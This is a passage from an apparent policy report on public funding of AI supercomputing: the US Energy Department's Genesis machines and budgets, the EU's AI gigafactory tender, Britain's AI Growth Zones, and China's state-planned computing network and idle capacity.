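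Lux opened to scientists on 16 November 2026, just over a year after the department announced it. The partners did not have to build a new campus because Oak Ridge already had power, cooling and data storage. AMD helped pay for the machine under what the laboratory calls a co-investment model, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). In return, AMD has access to about half of the machine's 3.5 million node-hours a year, according to a laboratory statement reported in The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). A node-hour is an hour's use of one of the machine's roughly 500 units, each with eight AI chips. TechRadar describes AMD's half as "up for sale", so AMD may rent some of it to others.

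The Genesis half equals about 1,600 chips running all year. Its first projects are designing fusion plants, developing models for new materials, and forecasting river flow and temperature for power plants in the Tennessee Valley.

It is hard to say whether half was a fair price, because the partners have not published what each paid. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives $1 billion for the whole deal, which covers Lux and the later Discovery. The arrangement at least gives the government a definite share of a working machine, which the Army does not yet have at Fort Bliss.

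Equinox was due in the first half of 2026, according to ITPro's *US Department of Energy's supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox*. TechRadar called Lux the first Genesis supercomputer to go live, so Equinox was probably still not open to users in mid-November. As part of the same deal, Oracle agreed to give the department immediate access to Oracle's AI computers, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. This access should have reduced the harm from any delay.

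Solstice would be much larger. In July 2026 Argonne asked companies and universities how they could help build and use a centre with 100,000 AI chips (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). The centre is probably Solstice under a new name, since the size, site and chip supplier match. Argonne expects the first phase to need at least $6 billion of private money over 18 months. Nvidia is an "anchor partner", which here means that it supplies the chips, not that it has promised to pay to use them.

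The $6 billion is plausible. In standard Nvidia racks, 100,000 chips would draw about 140 megawatts, and the Columbia Business School figures imply that a site that size would cost roughly $5.7 billion. Argonne has little choice but to look for private money, because $6 billion is more than four-fifths of the $7.14 billion the administration requested for the department's whole Office of Science in 2027.

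Investors will want a return, most obviously from renting capacity to commercial users. Argonne has asked who might reserve capacity or help fund the project, but it is still looking for a financial partner. If investors accept the same terms as AMD, scientists would get the equivalent of 50,000 chips, about 30 times as much as on Lux. But an infrastructure fund will probably ask for more than half the capacity because, unlike AMD, it doesn't sell chips and has no interest of its own in scientists using them.

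### How much of the money is new

The department's project awards come to about $434 million for the first year, according to UA.News, citing a science news report. Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that the department had already announced $320 million in December 2025 for a shared science cloud, data preparation and AI models, mostly at the national laboratories. The two amounts total about $750 million, some of which the department will spend over three years.

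Most of this looks like existing money under a new label. The department announced the $320 million little more than two weeks after Trump signed the order, which provided no funding. The March competition drew on six existing offices, including those for nuclear energy, electricity and the clean-up of old weapons sites. Those offices would have spent their budgets anyway. The programme has changed what the department pays for, but counting the full amount as extra support for research is misleading.

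FedScoop reports that around 15 other agencies have committed more than $5 billion. AIP reports that the programme covered 20 agencies by July, so some may have joined without promising money. The Defense Department is contributing more than $200 million from its 2026 budget and has more than $1.3 billion planned for 2027. NASA expects to contribute over $100 million over several years. Even with the Energy Department's own $750 million, these sums add up to less than half of the $5 billion. Agencies can also count AI projects they were already planning, and much of the 2027 money depends on Congress.

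Companies and other partners have promised $2.5 billion, up from $800 million in July. This support is new to the laboratories, but much of it is computing time, access to models, and tokens, the units in which companies charge for AI use. Google, for example, promised $40 million in tokens and cloud credits. If companies value these contributions at their normal prices, providing them may cost much less than $2.5 billion, particularly where computers would otherwise be idle. Some credits may also be for services researchers don't need.

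For 2027, the administration requested $1.2 billion for the department's new Office of AI and Quantum, mainly to support Lux, Equinox and Solstice. Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*, found that Congress had already approved this money under President Biden for hydrogen projects. Both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft would instead cap funding for Genesis work across three offices at about $468 million. The department is running on a temporary budget that expires on 11 December 2026.

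The department's awards, the other agencies' commitments and the partners' contributions total about $8.3 billion, without adjusting for double counting. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend that much on capital projects in about four days, and spend the equivalent of the department's own $750 million in nine hours.

The money is more significant for scientists, because $750 million equals about 9 per cent of the Office of Science's annual budget, although some of it comes from other offices. Gil says that lack of funding limits the programme's impact. He calls Genesis a "decade-long endeavor" that cannot reach its intended scale unless Congress adopts it as its own. He is right to worry, because a later president could revoke the order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order on data centres.

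### The dispute over other research budgets

Scientists were already worried about their funding when Genesis began. The Department of Energy had just announced new offices for AI and other priorities, and the science journalist Adrian Cho reported fears that it would carve them out of the Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences. "We can't abandon the rest of science," one longtime observer told him. In March 2026 the department announced that it would merge its particle physics and nuclear physics divisions. It cited "synergy", but many physicists expected the department to take money from their programmes to pay for Genesis.

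In *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI*, Almeida (2026) claims that nuclear physics programmes at the national laboratories lost about a third of their 2026 budgets to Genesis, even though Congress had kept the department's science funding roughly steady. The claim appeared on a vendor's blog, and the figure needs confirmation from budget documents.

In an interview for Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. The overall budget gives him some support, since the Office of Science received $8.4 billion this year, up from $8.2 billion, but individual programmes could still have had large cuts.

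Much of the disagreement may be about what counts as diversion. One Genesis award pays for AI in calculations of how quarks behave, and another for software to tune an isotope separator at a nuclear physics facility in Michigan. Gil can fairly say that this money still supports physics, but so can a physicist who had hoped to spend it on a detector or a doctoral student fairly say that it is gone. The department's funding call required teams to use AI, and some good experiments have no use for it. Genesis has probably taken money from such research, though not necessarily on the scale that Almeida claims. The department could settle the question by publishing what each programme spent outside Genesis in 2025 and 2026.

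For 2027 the administration proposed cutting the Office of Science by 13 per cent and the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research at universities, by 55 per cent. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under Biden, welcomed the Genesis awards but told Liu that they were no substitute for the foundation, which had paid for decades of the research behind modern AI. The foundation replied that its work complements the Energy Department's, which is a reason to fund both. An AI programme that depends on scientific data and trained scientists will suffer if the government stops paying for either.

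### Why Genesis is not a frontier AI programme

Since autumn 2026, the department has described the awards as "Super Intelligence" for science, but this is only the administration's new name for AI. The term and the comparison with the Manhattan Project both make Genesis sound like the single national project to build frontier AI that some authors want.

The order calls for models in particular scientific fields and for AI agents that can help with research. It does not call for the department to build the most capable general model. Gil told FedScoop people often overlook that "it's AI for something". The awards are consistent with this, since all 12 projects announced in October apply AI to a scientific or engineering problem.

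Lux, the only machine known to be open for Genesis, is far too small for frontier training. According to Nvidia, OpenAI trained and served its GPT-6 Astra model on a cluster of more than 100,000 Blackwell chips. The Genesis share of Lux has less than 2 per cent as many chips, each roughly as powerful. Many scientific models need much less computing power. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on 128 processor cores.

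However, DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energys Largest AI Supercomputer* reports that scientists will use Argonne's Equinox and Solstice systems to train "new frontier models" for open science. Solstice would have about as many chips as the cluster OpenAI used for Astra, so it could support a large general model, although private developers will probably be using bigger machines by the time it opens. The Department of Energy also launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative in August 2026, which could broaden the programme's aims if it extends to general models.

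Besides chips, the department would need engineers who have trained models at that scale, general training data and most of a 100,000-chip machine for months. Hundreds of research teams, and the investors who had paid for the machine, would lose access during that time. For now, researchers get their general models from partners such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This is much cheaper, but the companies decide how the models behave, and the laboratories could lose access if a company withdrew a model or let its contribution lapse. The laboratories can limit the disruption by running open-weight models on their own machines for work that has to continue for years.

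## European public funding for AI gigafactories

The European Union is trying to get large AI computing sites built by promising to be one of their customers. It calls the sites gigafactories and plans to support up to seven. Private consortia would build and run them, while the EU and its member states would buy part of the computing time for researchers, public bodies and smaller companies. As of early December 2026, the EU had not chosen any consortium and had extended its deadlines for bids three times. Only about €1 billion of the EU's own money is firmly committed.

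### AI factories and gigafactories

The EU already supports smaller sites called AI factories. Each combines a publicly funded supercomputer with staff who help companies and researchers use it. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU, participating countries and private members jointly buy supercomputers, is setting up 19 AI factories. Thirteen "antennas" also offer free support to start-ups and small firms, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

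The most powerful AI factory, JUPITER in Germany, has about as much computing power as 24,000 Nvidia H100s, an older chip used here only as a unit of measurement, according to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026). The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the law behind the gigafactories, describes the best AI factories as suitable mainly for "middle-range" models. According to the regulation, the next generation of frontier models is expected to need at least three to four times as many processors.

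The Commission first planned three to five gigafactories with 100,000 chips each, according to BeBeez's *European Commission receives 76 expressions of interest for AI gigafactories initiative* (2025). The tender now offers two sizes.

| | Medium site (Lot 1) | Large site (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at opening, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
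| Minimum power for computing after expansion | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| EU money for the first phase, firm | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for the expansion, conditional | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| National money | At least as much as the EU's | At least as much as the EU's |

These sites are small by American standards. At their minimum sizes, all seven would together have 930 megawatts of power for computing, less than Amazon's New Carlisle campus already has. A consortium could also reach 100,000 H100 equivalents with fewer than 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, because each is equivalent to more than two H100s. The required power would be enough for about twice as many Blackwells, but a bidder can ask for a lower power requirement if it gives reasons.

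### How the public money works

The regulation gives the EU two ways to support a gigafactory. The EU can pay up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing equipment and own the corresponding share of the machines for at least five years, or it can promise to buy computing time worth the same amount. In both cases, one or more countries must at least match the EU's contribution, and the consortium covers everything else, including the running costs.

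The tender uses the second option. A consortium signs a framework contract, has up to 18 months to open the site, and must then pass a technical audit. The EU and the states start paying only after the audit, in instalments over five years. The public therefore pays nothing for a site that never opens, and is much better protected than American taxpayers were when they backed Solyndra's loan. In exchange, EuroHPC will own none of the chips and will need a new contract for any computing time after the five years.

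The original plan relied more on a dedicated fund. In February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, an initiative to raise €200 billion for AI, including a €20 billion fund for gigafactories. Later that year, EuroHPC JU slides still listed defining the InvestAI facility as a task for the coming months. Planned public support has since fallen from €20 billion to about half that, according to e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard*. The Commission now speaks of up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors.

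Much of the public half of the funding is uncertain too. The EU has €1 billion available under its current budget. The other €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and is still being negotiated by governments and the European Parliament. Eighteen of the 27 member states have pledged a total of about €3 billion, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, which relays a report by Politico. That is enough to match the EU's money for the first phase but €2 billion short of what the full programme would need.

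### A worked example

EuroHPC estimates that a gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. Suppose a large one costs €5 billion and computing equipment makes up 70 per cent of that, the share Brookfield expects at Paducah.

| Item | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | €3.5 billion | Consortium, in advance |
| Building, power and cooling | €1.5 billion | Consortium, in advance |
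| EU purchases of computing time (17 per cent of the equipment cost) | €595 million | EU, in instalments |
| National purchases of computing time | At least €595 million | One or more member states, in instalments |
| Investment left to recover from other customers | €3.81 billion | Consortium, which also pays the running costs |

The public purchases would equal about 24 per cent of the investment. Only €400 million of the €1.19 billion would be committed at the start, half from the EU and half from national governments. If the next EU budget provided nothing, the site might not expand beyond its first phase.

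In this example, the EU also could not spend its full €1 billion on the site. For the EU's 17 per cent share to reach that amount, the consortium would have to buy €5.9 billion of computing equipment, more than EuroHPC's estimate for the whole project. For the EU to spend all €5 billion across the seven sites, the consortia would need about €29 billion of equipment, plus buildings and power supplies. The Commission expects total investment of just over €30 billion, so the EU will spend less than €5 billion unless the consortia build much more than the Commission expects.

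The regulation makes the public's computing time proportional to the public money spent, but the exact amount depends on the prices that bidders offer. The Epoch AI and Columbia figures imply that a site costs about a fifth of its construction price each year, or roughly €1 billion here. Public purchases of €1.19 billion, spread evenly over five years, would come to €238 million a year, enough to buy about 23 per cent of the capacity if the consortium charged only its costs. A profit margin would reduce that share, while the volume discounts that EuroHPC asks for would increase it.

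The expansion must cost no more per unit of performance than the original bid. This is a weak limit, because computing usually gets cheaper with each generation of chips. EuroHPC should ask for at least part of that saving, or it could still be paying 2027 prices in the early 2030s.

### Who can use the public share

The EU's share of computing time will be free for public bodies, small and growing companies working on their own innovations, and companies using it in certain EU-funded research. EuroHPC's board sets the detailed rules and must step in if one type of user gets far too much of the time relative to demand.

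Under the first contracts, half of the public computing time at medium sites and 40 per cent at large ones is for ready-made AI services, such as access to models that the operator already hosts. The rest comes with tools for developing and training models. This split seems sensible for hospitals and small firms, few of which will ever train a large model, but it makes the gigafactories more like ordinary cloud providers than their name suggests.

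The consortium runs the site and chooses its commercial customers, but each gigafactory will also have a governance body made up of the Commission and the countries that fund it. The consortium needs this body's approval to change the site's ownership or strategic purpose, or to sign an access agreement with a foreign entity that might threaten European security. It must also screen users across the whole facility, including the parts it rents to large cloud companies. The EU would be contributing revenue to the gigafactories, while the US Energy Department is contributing land at Paducah and has announced no such powers there.

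### From 76 proposals to a delayed tender

The Commission received 76 expressions of interest by its deadline of 20 June 2025. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later put the total at 77, covering 60 locations, and said officials had expected only four or five, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Expressions of interest did not commit anyone to spending money, so the total is weak evidence of how many consortia can finance a site.

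EuroHPC planned to open the formal competition in the last quarter of 2025. But it had no legal power to support gigafactories until the amended regulation took effect on 20 January 2026, as EuroHPC JU (2026) announced, and it opened the call only on 30 July. Bids were due on 12 November. In October, after receiving no bids, it moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Companies often submit large bids in the last few days, so the lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline is weak evidence of a lack of interest.

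EuroHPC's next extension, on 5 November, is more worrying. It gave bidders for medium sites until 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures and commit money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable" but said member states had asked for it. At the end of the month, EuroHPC also extended the deadline for large sites to 30 December to give bidders more time, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

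The Commission still plans to choose the winners in early 2027. Virkkunen expects the first projects to start around the end of that year, according to Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*. If by "start" she means signing contracts, the first site might not open until mid-2029.

National funding is the tightest constraint on the medium sites. According to Agence Europe, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland are taking part in that competition. Antena 3 reports that France, Denmark, Poland and Czechia have each pledged €100 million, the minimum for the first phase. Each winning country, alone or with partners, would need to find another €400 million to receive the EU's maximum contribution to the expansion. The Dutch government decided not to take part because its budget had no room for the commitment. Governments could have used unspent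 money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, but they had to transfer it to EuroHPC by 31 August 2026.

Several consortia have made their plans public:

- Spain is bidding for a large site with a group that includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. Portugal has been negotiating a joint bid with Spain.
- České Radiokomunikace, a Czech telecoms company, wants a gigafactory near Prague. It has already started work on the data centre and intends to open it even if it loses.
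- AIGF Northern brings together Nokia, the cloud company Nscale, the Swedish telecoms operator Telia and others. It would link existing sites in the Nordic and Baltic countries, according to ITPro's *Nokia and Nscale team up on new Nordic AI compute consortium*. Links alone will not be enough, because at least one site must reach 75,000 H100 equivalents by itself.

The Czech project makes it unclear how much the public money changes. EuroHPC gives bidders 18 months from signing the contract to open the site, less than half the time that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated for a German data centre. Bidders that already have permits and a grid connection will find that deadline much easier to meet, so the tender favours projects that might go ahead anyway. The EU would still get its computing time and its vetoes, but it should not count all of the private investment as a result of its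 support.

### Independence from American companies

Supporters of the programme mainly want Europe to depend less on foreign technology. Von der Leyen said in September 2025 that "a European AI is essential for our future independence", and Virkkunen has called access to computing on this scale a "strategic necessity" (Quartz, 2026). Their concern is reasonable, since a European hospital or ministry that relies on an American cloud company could lose access in a trade dispute, and American courts can order the company to hand over data stored in Europe.

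The tender addresses this risk fairly well for the core of each site. An EU-controlled company must lead the consortium. The staff who run the computers must work inside the EU, and operational data must stay there. Other members can come from any country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, so American companies can take part.

But large customers that rent capacity for their own cloud services do not have to meet all of these conditions. An American cloud company could therefore rent much of a gigafactory and sell services from it largely on its usual terms. The building's European ownership would give little independence to a French start-up that bought those services.

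In March, the German AI industry association, KI Bundesverband (2026), supported strict safeguards and asked EuroHPC to reject any consortium in which large non-European cloud companies had a dominant position. The requirement for an EU-controlled leader partly meets that request, but a customer that rents most of a site can have great influence without owning any of it. Limiting the share that any one foreign cloud company can rent would address this more directly. The tender instead asks bidders for a plan to broaden their customer base over time.

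The rules on technology are looser still. Bidders should have European-controlled software running within four years of opening, when only about a year of the public purchases would remain. EuroHPC merely encourages them to introduce European chips. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that the chips will remain American. According to CDE Almería, the Commission has followed up the EU's trade deal with the United States by signing letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help consortia obtain chips. These letters may shorten the wait, but they make the programme more dependent on good relations with Washington. Requiring European chips now would be worse, because no European company makes competitive ones and the sites would have even fewer customers.

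### Whether enough customers will come

Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that European demand alone may not be enough to keep the sites in business. The think tank points out that the companies best able to fill them are the American ones whose dominance the programme is meant to reduce. It also cites the Commission's impact assessment for a planned cloud law, which found that data centre operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts repay the investment faster.

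The costs support this concern. If each medium site cost €4 billion and each large one €5 billion, all seven would cost about €6.4 billion a year to own and run, on the same assumptions as before. Public purchases at the 17 per cent limit, matched by equal national funding, would cover about €1.5 billion. Other customers would have to pay nearly €5 billion a year for the consortia to break even. Small firms will not provide much of that, particularly since many can use the public share for free.

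Supporters can reply that demand for AI computing has repeatedly outgrown forecasts, and that European companies will not develop large models if they have nowhere to train them. Bidders must also show evidence of customers, such as letters of intent or signed contracts. EuroHPC should give signed contracts far more weight than letters of intent, because the 76 expressions of interest committed nobody to much.

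Europe's electricity prices make the sites less competitive. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, estimated in his 2024 report on competitiveness that European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. In the Carnegie model, a price difference that large would cost a site about as much as ten to twenty months of delay. Governments cannot easily close the price gap, but they can reduce delays by issuing permits faster and keeping the deadline fixed.

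The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, reviewed earlier AI programmes in 2024. It found that EU investment had not kept pace with the global leaders and that the Commission had coordinated poorly with member states. The review predates the gigafactory plan, so it did not assess whether the sites are good value. But the gigafactory deadline has slipped where the plan depends on 18 national budgets, which requires the kind of coordination the auditors criticised.

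### Who would train a frontier model there

The regulation lists the development of foundation models, large general models on which other products are built, among the purposes of the gigafactories. The EU can give free computing time to European projects that develop open frontier models, and it would choose those projects through a competition. If the public share of a large site were 23 per cent, it would equal about 12 weeks a year on the whole machine.

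A developer might struggle to use a gigafactory for a single large training run, because the consortium only has to make its "best efforts" to set aside a large block of chips for one, by agreement with the public authorities. The consortium will also have commercial customers who expect uninterrupted service. The EU should negotiate a guaranteed training period before it signs, because it will have much less bargaining power once the site is full.

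A large gigafactory at its minimum size would have at most half the computing power of OpenAI's cluster for GPT-6 Astra, and the first gigafactory will probably open more than two years after that model's release. A team could still train a useful open model there, particularly for European languages or scientific work. The model is unlikely to match the best American ones unless the consortium builds a gigafactory far larger than the minimum. The tender sets no upper limit on size.

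The programme also has no obvious team to use the gigafactories. Mistral, a French company and Europe's best-known developer of general models, has been building its own computing capacity. A shared European or international laboratory could also use them, but none exists on the necessary scale.

### Britain's alternative

Britain is outside the EU programme and has relied more on planning and grid connections to attract private data centres. Since January 2025 the government has designated AI Growth Zones, which it promises faster planning decisions and help with electricity supply. The first is at Culham in Oxfordshire, on land owned by the UK Atomic Energy Authority, the public body for fusion research. The government proposed a private data centre there that would start at about 100 megawatts and could grow to 500. As with the US Energy Department's sites, the state would contribute land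 and a power connection, and a company would pay for the rest.

Britain funds public research computing separately from the EU. Its largest AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost about £225 million. It resembles an EU AI factory, though it has less than a quarter of JUPITER's computing power. Because the public paid for the whole machine, officials can allocate its time to researchers without negotiating with a commercial owner.

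Private investment has proved less dependable. In September 2025 OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced Stargate UK, which would start with up to 8,000 chips and might grow to 31,000, partly at a site in the growth zone in north-east England. OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, and it is unclear whether work has resumed. The government could withhold faster planning and grid connections, but that gave it little leverage over a company that no longer wanted to build.

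## China's state-planned computing network

China's government decides which regions should host large data centres and, increasingly, which chips they may use, but no single agency owns or runs the sites. Since 2022 the government has steered builders towards provinces with cheap land and power under a plan called "East Data, West Computing", and it now wants to link data centres across the country into one network. Capacity has grown very quickly, and much of it is idle. The plan concerns infrastructure, while private or listed companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba do most of the research on the leading Chinese models.

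### From eight hubs to one network

In February 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, launched eight computing hubs containing ten clusters of data centres. Four hubs are near many customers, in the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou and in the Chengdu–Chongqing area in the south-west. The other four are in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. Most data centres were in the east, where land and energy were short, according to CGTN's *China plans to build 8 national computing hubs* (2022). *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) compares the plan with earlier Chinese projects that moved water, electricity and gas between regions.

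The second stage began in December 2023, when the NDRC, the new National Data Administration and three other bodies published a plan for a national computing network. City, provincial and regional scheduling platforms would connect to a national one, according to an official interviewed in *深入实施“东数西算”工程 促进各类各区域算力资源一体化调运* (2024), republished by the Ewenki Autonomous Banner government. In principle, a customer submits a job to a platform, which finds a linked data centre with suitable free chips and sends the work there. A later action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, calls for linking most "public" computing power to common standards by 2028. "Public" seems to mean capacity that operators offer to outside customers, so a company might not have to connect its private cluster.

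The network became a higher political priority in 2026. The five-year plan to 2030 includes it, and the government counts it among six national networks, alongside water and electricity. In October the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines on it, according to Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*. According to Global Times' *China Unveils 2030 Roadmap for Next-generation Networks* (2026), three agencies published a communications roadmap on 26 November. The roadmap includes a single national platform to monitor and schedule computing, and links of 400 and 800 gigabits per second between the hubs and their customers.

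### How Beijing directs sites it does not own

The central government's most direct tool is its control of the big telecoms companies. Under a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years, China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres, according to Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*. Most of the money would come from long-term government bonds and state investment funds, supplemented by bank loans and private capital. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the plan was still in early discussions, so the total could change.

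In July the NDRC cited estimates of 4 trillion yuan of investment in the computing network between 2026 and 2030, twice Bloomberg's figure. Bloomberg's figure leaves out private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which may explain part of the difference, but nobody has published an analysis reconciling the two, and adding them together would be wrong. Even the higher figure comes to about $120 billion a year, roughly a sixth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend in 2026. Building is cheaper in China, which narrows the gap somewhat.

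The telecoms companies also own the long-distance fibre. In March 2024 Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, said his agency would guide the companies to open shared links between some hubs and lower the fees, according to Shen's *国家数据局：五方面推进全国一体化算力网建设*. Liu also said the state would not support localities and companies that did not qualify to build.

Local governments turn the central government's broad aims into numerical targets. The Chongqing government's draft plan, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案（2025—2027年）*, sets a target of raising the AI computing that the city can schedule from 30,000 petaflops (here, a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second) in 2025 to 110,000 in 2027. Local governments also control land. The state owns all urban land in China, and local governments grant companies the right to use it for a fixed term. Yang and He (2022) report in *释放发展潜能 “东数西算”算力向西火热挺进*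 that within months of the network's launch in 2022, Qingyang, a small city in Gansu, was laying out an industrial park of more than 17,000 mu, about 11 square kilometres.

Qingyang had started only seven projects by then, worth just under 2 billion yuan. The mismatch between land and projects is understandable because local officials gain investment and growth figures when construction starts, while any shortage of customers appears years later. Building more halls does not give eastern cities a reason to send work west. Wang Jiandong, a planner at a state research centre, suggested to Yang and He that eastern and western cities should share the resulting tax revenue and GDP, which would give eastern cities that reason.

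Cheap electricity is the west's main attraction for data centres. A data centre in Inner Mongolia pays about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.76 to 0.80 around Beijing and Shanghai, according to a China Mobile manager quoted in Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*. A site that draws 100 megawatts all year would save nearly 400 million yuan, or about $57 million. Epoch AI's cost model implies that such a site costs about $850 million a year to own and run, so leaving its chips idle for one extra month would cancel the whole saving. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were also cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips.

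### Which chips the state will pay for

In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Thubron's *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers* says that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would consider projects further along case by case. Reuters's two sources did not know whether the guidance applied nationwide. At least one project in the north-west stopped before construction began. Most Chinese data centres have received some state money, so a strict reading of the guidance would cover most of the country's data centres.

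The draft spending plan is slightly looser and would require at least 80 per cent of technology to come from Chinese suppliers. Both rules could apply if foreign firms supplied only other equipment, but no published text confirms this. Nine Chinese AI chips, including some from Huawei and Alibaba, have passed a government security review that allows their use in sensitive sectors, according to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*.

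The policy makes sense as protection against American export controls, and guaranteed orders help Chinese chipmakers improve, but it is expensive for the data centres. Most AI software was written for Nvidia chips, and moving a model to another maker's chips takes time and skilled staff. According to UDN's *陸官方力推算力網 市場訂單爆發、客戶買單意願高*, Shi Tianhui, co-founder of a company that helps customers make this switch, says many of them buy Chinese machines and then struggle to run them efficiently. His company profits from the problem, but users and state planners describe it too.

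### How much China has built

China had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing at the end of September 2026, up 146 per cent in a year, according to official figures in IThome's *今年前三季度我国数字产业收入超 32 万亿元，同比增长 14.8%* (2026). If the total measures the chips' peak speed at the usual precision, it equals about 2.6 million Nvidia H100s. The EU measures its gigafactories in the same unit, and all seven together would have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s after expansion, at their minimum sizes.

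The trend in China's intelligent computing capacity is more reliable than the total, because estimates of the total differ. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (Global Times, 2026) gives the National Data Administration's figure of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025. *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* (Global Times) reports that the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur expected capacity to grow 87.9 per cent to 2,576.5 exaflops in 2026, which implies about 1,370 for 2025. The official figure is about a sixth higher, probably because the two counts include different machines.

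Estimates of China's share of world computing vary even more. Wu Hequan, a senior engineer, told a conference in September that China had 21 per cent and the United States 46 per cent, according to Global Times' *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026). *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (Guo, 2026), an opinion article by a Shanghai academic, puts the shares at 14.5 and 68.9 per cent at the end of 2025. The United States therefore has either about twice or nearly five times as much computing as China, and neither estimate is reliable enough to support an argument that depends on which is right.

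Electricity data provide a physical check on the reported growth in AI computing. Internet data services used 89.2 billion kilowatt-hours in the first ten months of 2026, up 40.8 per cent, according to the energy regulator's figures in IThome's *我国前 10 月全社会用电量同比增长 3.7%，全国互联网等数据服务业用电增速超 40%*. This confirms a real boom, with an average draw of about 12 gigawatts, but electricity use grew much more slowly than reported AI computing. Some gap is expected because newer chips do more work per unit of electricity and the category includes ordinary servers, though idle chips would widen it.

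The number of large sites has also grown. China had 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each by autumn 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian report on an industry conference. In August the energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, that it calls the world's largest single AI computing facility. That claim is based on the campus's planned total of two gigawatts. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) relies on the company's statement and includes no independent measurement of how much capacity is running.

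### How much stands idle

People often confuse two common measures, rack occupancy and utilisation. Rack occupancy is the share of rack space in use. It was 71.4 per cent nationwide at the end of June 2026, according to Study Times, a newspaper of the Communist Party's training school, as reported in The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026). Utilisation is the share of the chips' capacity doing useful work, which can be low even when the racks are full. Guo puts it at 36.8 per cent for AI computing across more than 500 centres.

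The occupancy figure deserves more trust because it comes from an official publication with no obvious reason to make the programme look bad, but it includes older data centres that would be hard to use for AI. Guo combines data from ministries, a state research institute, IDC and Inspur without explaining how, so 36.8 per cent is best read as "well under half". He contrasts it with a vacancy rate of 1 per cent in North America, but that rate measures unrented space, and American chips are idle more than 1 per cent of the time.

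His claim of a shortage is also weakly supported. He says demand for high-end AI computing in 2026 will exceed supply by about 17 per cent, but his demand figure, 2,576.5 exaflops, is identical to IDC and Inspur's forecast of capacity. China passed that level in September. Waiting lists show that good chips are scarce, but his calculation doesn't measure that shortage.

Mismatched chips seem to be the main cause of idleness. Guo reports that centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips run close to full, while most of those with lesser-known brands stand idle. According to Study Times, some companies backed by local governments bought low- and mid-range chips that could not keep up with large models. Big internet companies kept their own advanced chips in full use. The rule on domestic chips works reasonably well where it leads to orders for Huawei, but it can also lead a small city to buy chips that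 few developers want.

Some buildings are unsuitable too. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that older halls often cannot house AI servers and that converting them is expensive.

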